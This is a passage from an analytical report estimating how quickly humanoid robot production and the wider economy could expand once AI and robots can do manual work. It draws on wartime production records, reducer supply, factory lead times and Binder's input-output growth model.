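| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

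In the most comparable cases, growth sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. That range leaves out synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, and drones, which grew least.

Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. By then, they expect factories to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling output every nine months, which multiplies it by about 2.5 each year. A shock would raise that annual multiplier to between 3.5 and 5.5. Over three years, output would grow 44-fold to 170-fold, reaching 9 million to 34 million humanoids a year. They give the range as roughly 10 to 30 million by the end of 2030.

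The upper end looks too high. A multiplier of 5.5 is larger than any in the table. The method assumes that a shock speeds up growth by the same factor whether a product was already growing fast or hardly growing, and the six cases offer little evidence of that. US tanks were growing fastest before the shock, but their growth sped up by less than that of fighters.

### Factories and gears

The study's second estimate covers what a robot maker would have to build and buy. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, though 10 to 12 is more usual, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a Western car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the plants, and another 40,000 to 120,000 could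 run them, so labor is not the main obstacle.

The Western lead time is close to the wartime record, in which American products that needed new plants took 18 to 26 months to reach volume production. The Chinese figure is less comparable because it relies on Tesla's Shanghai plant, which took eight months to go from groundbreaking to trial production. Volume production can come much later, as Chrysler found at the Detroit Tank Arsenal.

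The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. The table shows how many humanoid robots a year the world's supply could support if robot makers took all of it.

| Type of reducer | Made each year | Used in one humanoid | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
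| Strain wave | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

A billion humanoids a year, as in Todd's estimate, would need 2,000 times as many planetary reducers as the world makes now. Robots with dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers or more. But making reducers doesn't require clean rooms, and Chinese companies are already expanding fast. Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

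From these limits, they judge that the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would need unusual luck. These figures are lower than the historical estimate mainly because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of fast growth. If output stayed at 200,000 for the first year and then grew by the multipliers in the historical estimate, it would reach only 2.5 to 6 million.

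Increasing humanoid robot production from 200,000 to between 5 and 10 million in three years would be a 25- to 50-fold rise, well within what American tank makers achieved. This is probably the best available estimate of how fast production could grow, provided the robots work.

Tesla is now testing how quickly a company can convert a car plant to make humanoid robots. In July 2026 it announced that it had removed the assembly lines for two car models at its Fremont, California plant in 46 days, to make room for a planned output of a million robots a year (Auto24, *Tesla розібрала свій автозавод у Фремонті*). By October 21 it had started production there, but it called this stage an "Early Ramp" and gave no output target (EconoTimes, 2026, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*). Elon Musk said customers could receive robots in 2027 (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid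 production in California*).

Tesla cleared the floor in less than two months, but its first robots are a poor guide to when it will reach volume production, just as the first T-34s built at Gorky were a poor guide to when that plant would. Making a million robots a year with the parts counted above would take twice as many planetary reducers as the world makes now.

### Whether the robots would last

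All of these estimates assume a robot that already does the job. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars and robots, thinks getting to that point is the hard part. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, he expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. He points to sidewalk delivery robots that seemed ready to spread when he saw them six years earlier. The company behind them has grown, but the robots still aren't everywhere.

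Cotra thinks that weak software holds humanoid robots back more than weak bodies do. If she is right, a better model could make existing designs useful at once, and manufacturers would be increasing production of a known product. If Lee is right, engineers would first have to develop better hands and longer-lasting joints. The wartime record suggests that getting a new device into mass use takes about two and a half years even in an emergency, starting from a working version.

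Lee's examples come from companies that were not rushing. The crash programs were 1.5 to 4.5 times as fast as their peacetime baselines, and a similar speedup would cut his 10 to 20 years to between two and 13. That range is too wide to settle the argument, but its lower end is close to the three years in Epoch AI's scenario.

Durability also matters because new robots have to replace broken ones. Factories making 10 million robots a year could keep 30 million at work if each lasted three years, but fewer than 200,000 if each lasted a week, as in Lee's example of an uneconomic robot. Soviet tank makers had the same problem in the winter of 1941.

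### When the whole economy has to grow

Tens of millions of robots would also need steel, machinery and electricity to work with. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant maker Coefficient Giving, asks how fast an economy could expand if AI and robots could do all the work people do. He uses US government input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, along with data on the equipment each industry owns.

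For a single industry the calculation is short. Suppose a dollar of output uses up a dollars of materials and services and requires k dollars of equipment, of which a share d wears out each year. If the owners reinvest everything that is left, the industry grows at the rate

g = (1 − a)/k − d

With a = 0.5, k = 0.6 and d = 0.1, it grows at 73 percent a year and doubles in just under a year. Binder does the same calculation for all industries at once, counting robots and chips as equipment that replaces workers, and finds that the economy doubles about once a year, or every 20 months if it reinvests only half of its output.

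Binder assumes that every industry keeps using the techniques of 2017, the year of his data. New inventions would presumably speed up growth, so he considers the estimate conservative.

Today's economy could not grow that fast at first, because it makes mostly consumer goods and services and relatively few machines. Binder therefore modeled the transition in 71 sectors, with a planner who invests for growth while people consume as much as they do now. Of the sectors that growth depends on, energy takes longest to expand, because it is already a large industry and power plants require a lot of equipment. The table shows how long energy output takes to grow.

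| Energy output | Equipment used as much as today | Equipment running around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These times leave out construction delays. If new buildings took half a year and new equipment about five weeks, the 2.4 years would become about four years.

In the model, converting existing factories and buildings saves at most a few months, even if builders could reuse every part of what they tore down. The country has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but most of it makes things that people still need, and much of the rest is housing, which can't be used to make machines. Conversion can still speed up particular products, as it did with trucks and jeeps in wartime. Converting a car plant could bring robots forward by a year or more in a Western country, but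 it would not generate electricity.

The second doubling is faster because the automated part of the economy has grown from almost nothing to a large share. Suppose investors put 13 percent of today's yearly output, Y, into an automated sector, about the share that now goes into buildings and equipment. If the sector reinvests everything and grows at rate r, after t years it has capital of

K = (0.13 × Y/r) × (e^(rt) − 1)

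The new sector matches the old economy's output, doubling the total, when its capital reaches about three times Y. With r = 0.6, that takes 4.5 years. Total output doubles again 1.8 years later, because by then the new sector is growing mostly from its own output. If investors put in 0.1 percent of Y each year, the first doubling would take about 12.5 years.

Wartime experience suggests that the first doubling would take longer than the model implies. Government investment raised American productive capacity by as much as 50 percent during the Second World War, with far more slack and political will than most countries have. Workers were scarce then and would not be in Binder's economy, so it could do better. But the model's five weeks for equipment is optimistic when large transformers take about two and a half years to arrive. Binder treats such waits as queues that more production would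 clear, but manufacturers would first have to build the extra plants. He accepts that early delays could be longer than his figures.

Better energy technology could shorten the first doubling. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that robots could build and that might double in capacity within weeks. Nobody has built one, so it would also have to go through the stages before production.

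Binder argues that slow adoption would delay this growth by a few years without stopping it, which hardly matters when nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for a forecast of the century, but for a government in a race or a crisis, a few years could decide the outcome. Binder notes that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Vasco Grilo, who shared Moorhouse's podcast interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), wrote that Binder's analyses show that such explosive growth is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

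### People directed by AI

A country could use AI in its factories before it had robots to replace the workers. Forethought, a research organization, argues in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI would first raise output by directing human workers. They would wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch their work and advise them as they went. AI would also plan whole factories. Robots would replace the workers later, and Forethought estimates that the number of robots would at first double about once a year.

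Forethought estimates a roughly tenfold gain from this first stage. Workers would become about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better-run organizations would add a factor of three, the gap between top firms and average ones. Moving office workers to manual jobs would add another factor of two. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

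This is probably much too high for the first few years. The best workers tend to work for the best firms, so multiplying the two gaps counts some of the same advantage twice. Binder later estimated that a factory better than 90 percent of its rivals makes about 50 percent more than the average one from the same inputs, and that better management and equipment could close only about a third of that gap. Even under extreme pressure, Soviet engineering and metalworking plants raised output per hour only 1.8-fold between 1940 and 1942, though gains on single products, such as the T-34's hull, were much larger.

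Making ten times as many machines would also take nearly ten times as much steel and much more electricity, however well people worked. If the energy supply takes several years to double, directing workers better could not raise total production tenfold before then.

AI direction would help most where a program is delayed because people need training, as when the US Navy needed radar operators. An AI that knew the equipment could have coached them on the job. AI direction might also shorten the months of adjustment between a factory's opening and its full output. It would do much less to shorten the wait for a forging press.

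Estimates differ on how many people such a system needs. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people freed from the other tasks could move to that one. Replying to a similar argument from Cotra, Lee says the remaining tasks are scattered, so if a mine in Chile needs a repair that no robot can do, somebody has to be there. He thinks the system would need tens of millions of people, while Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough.
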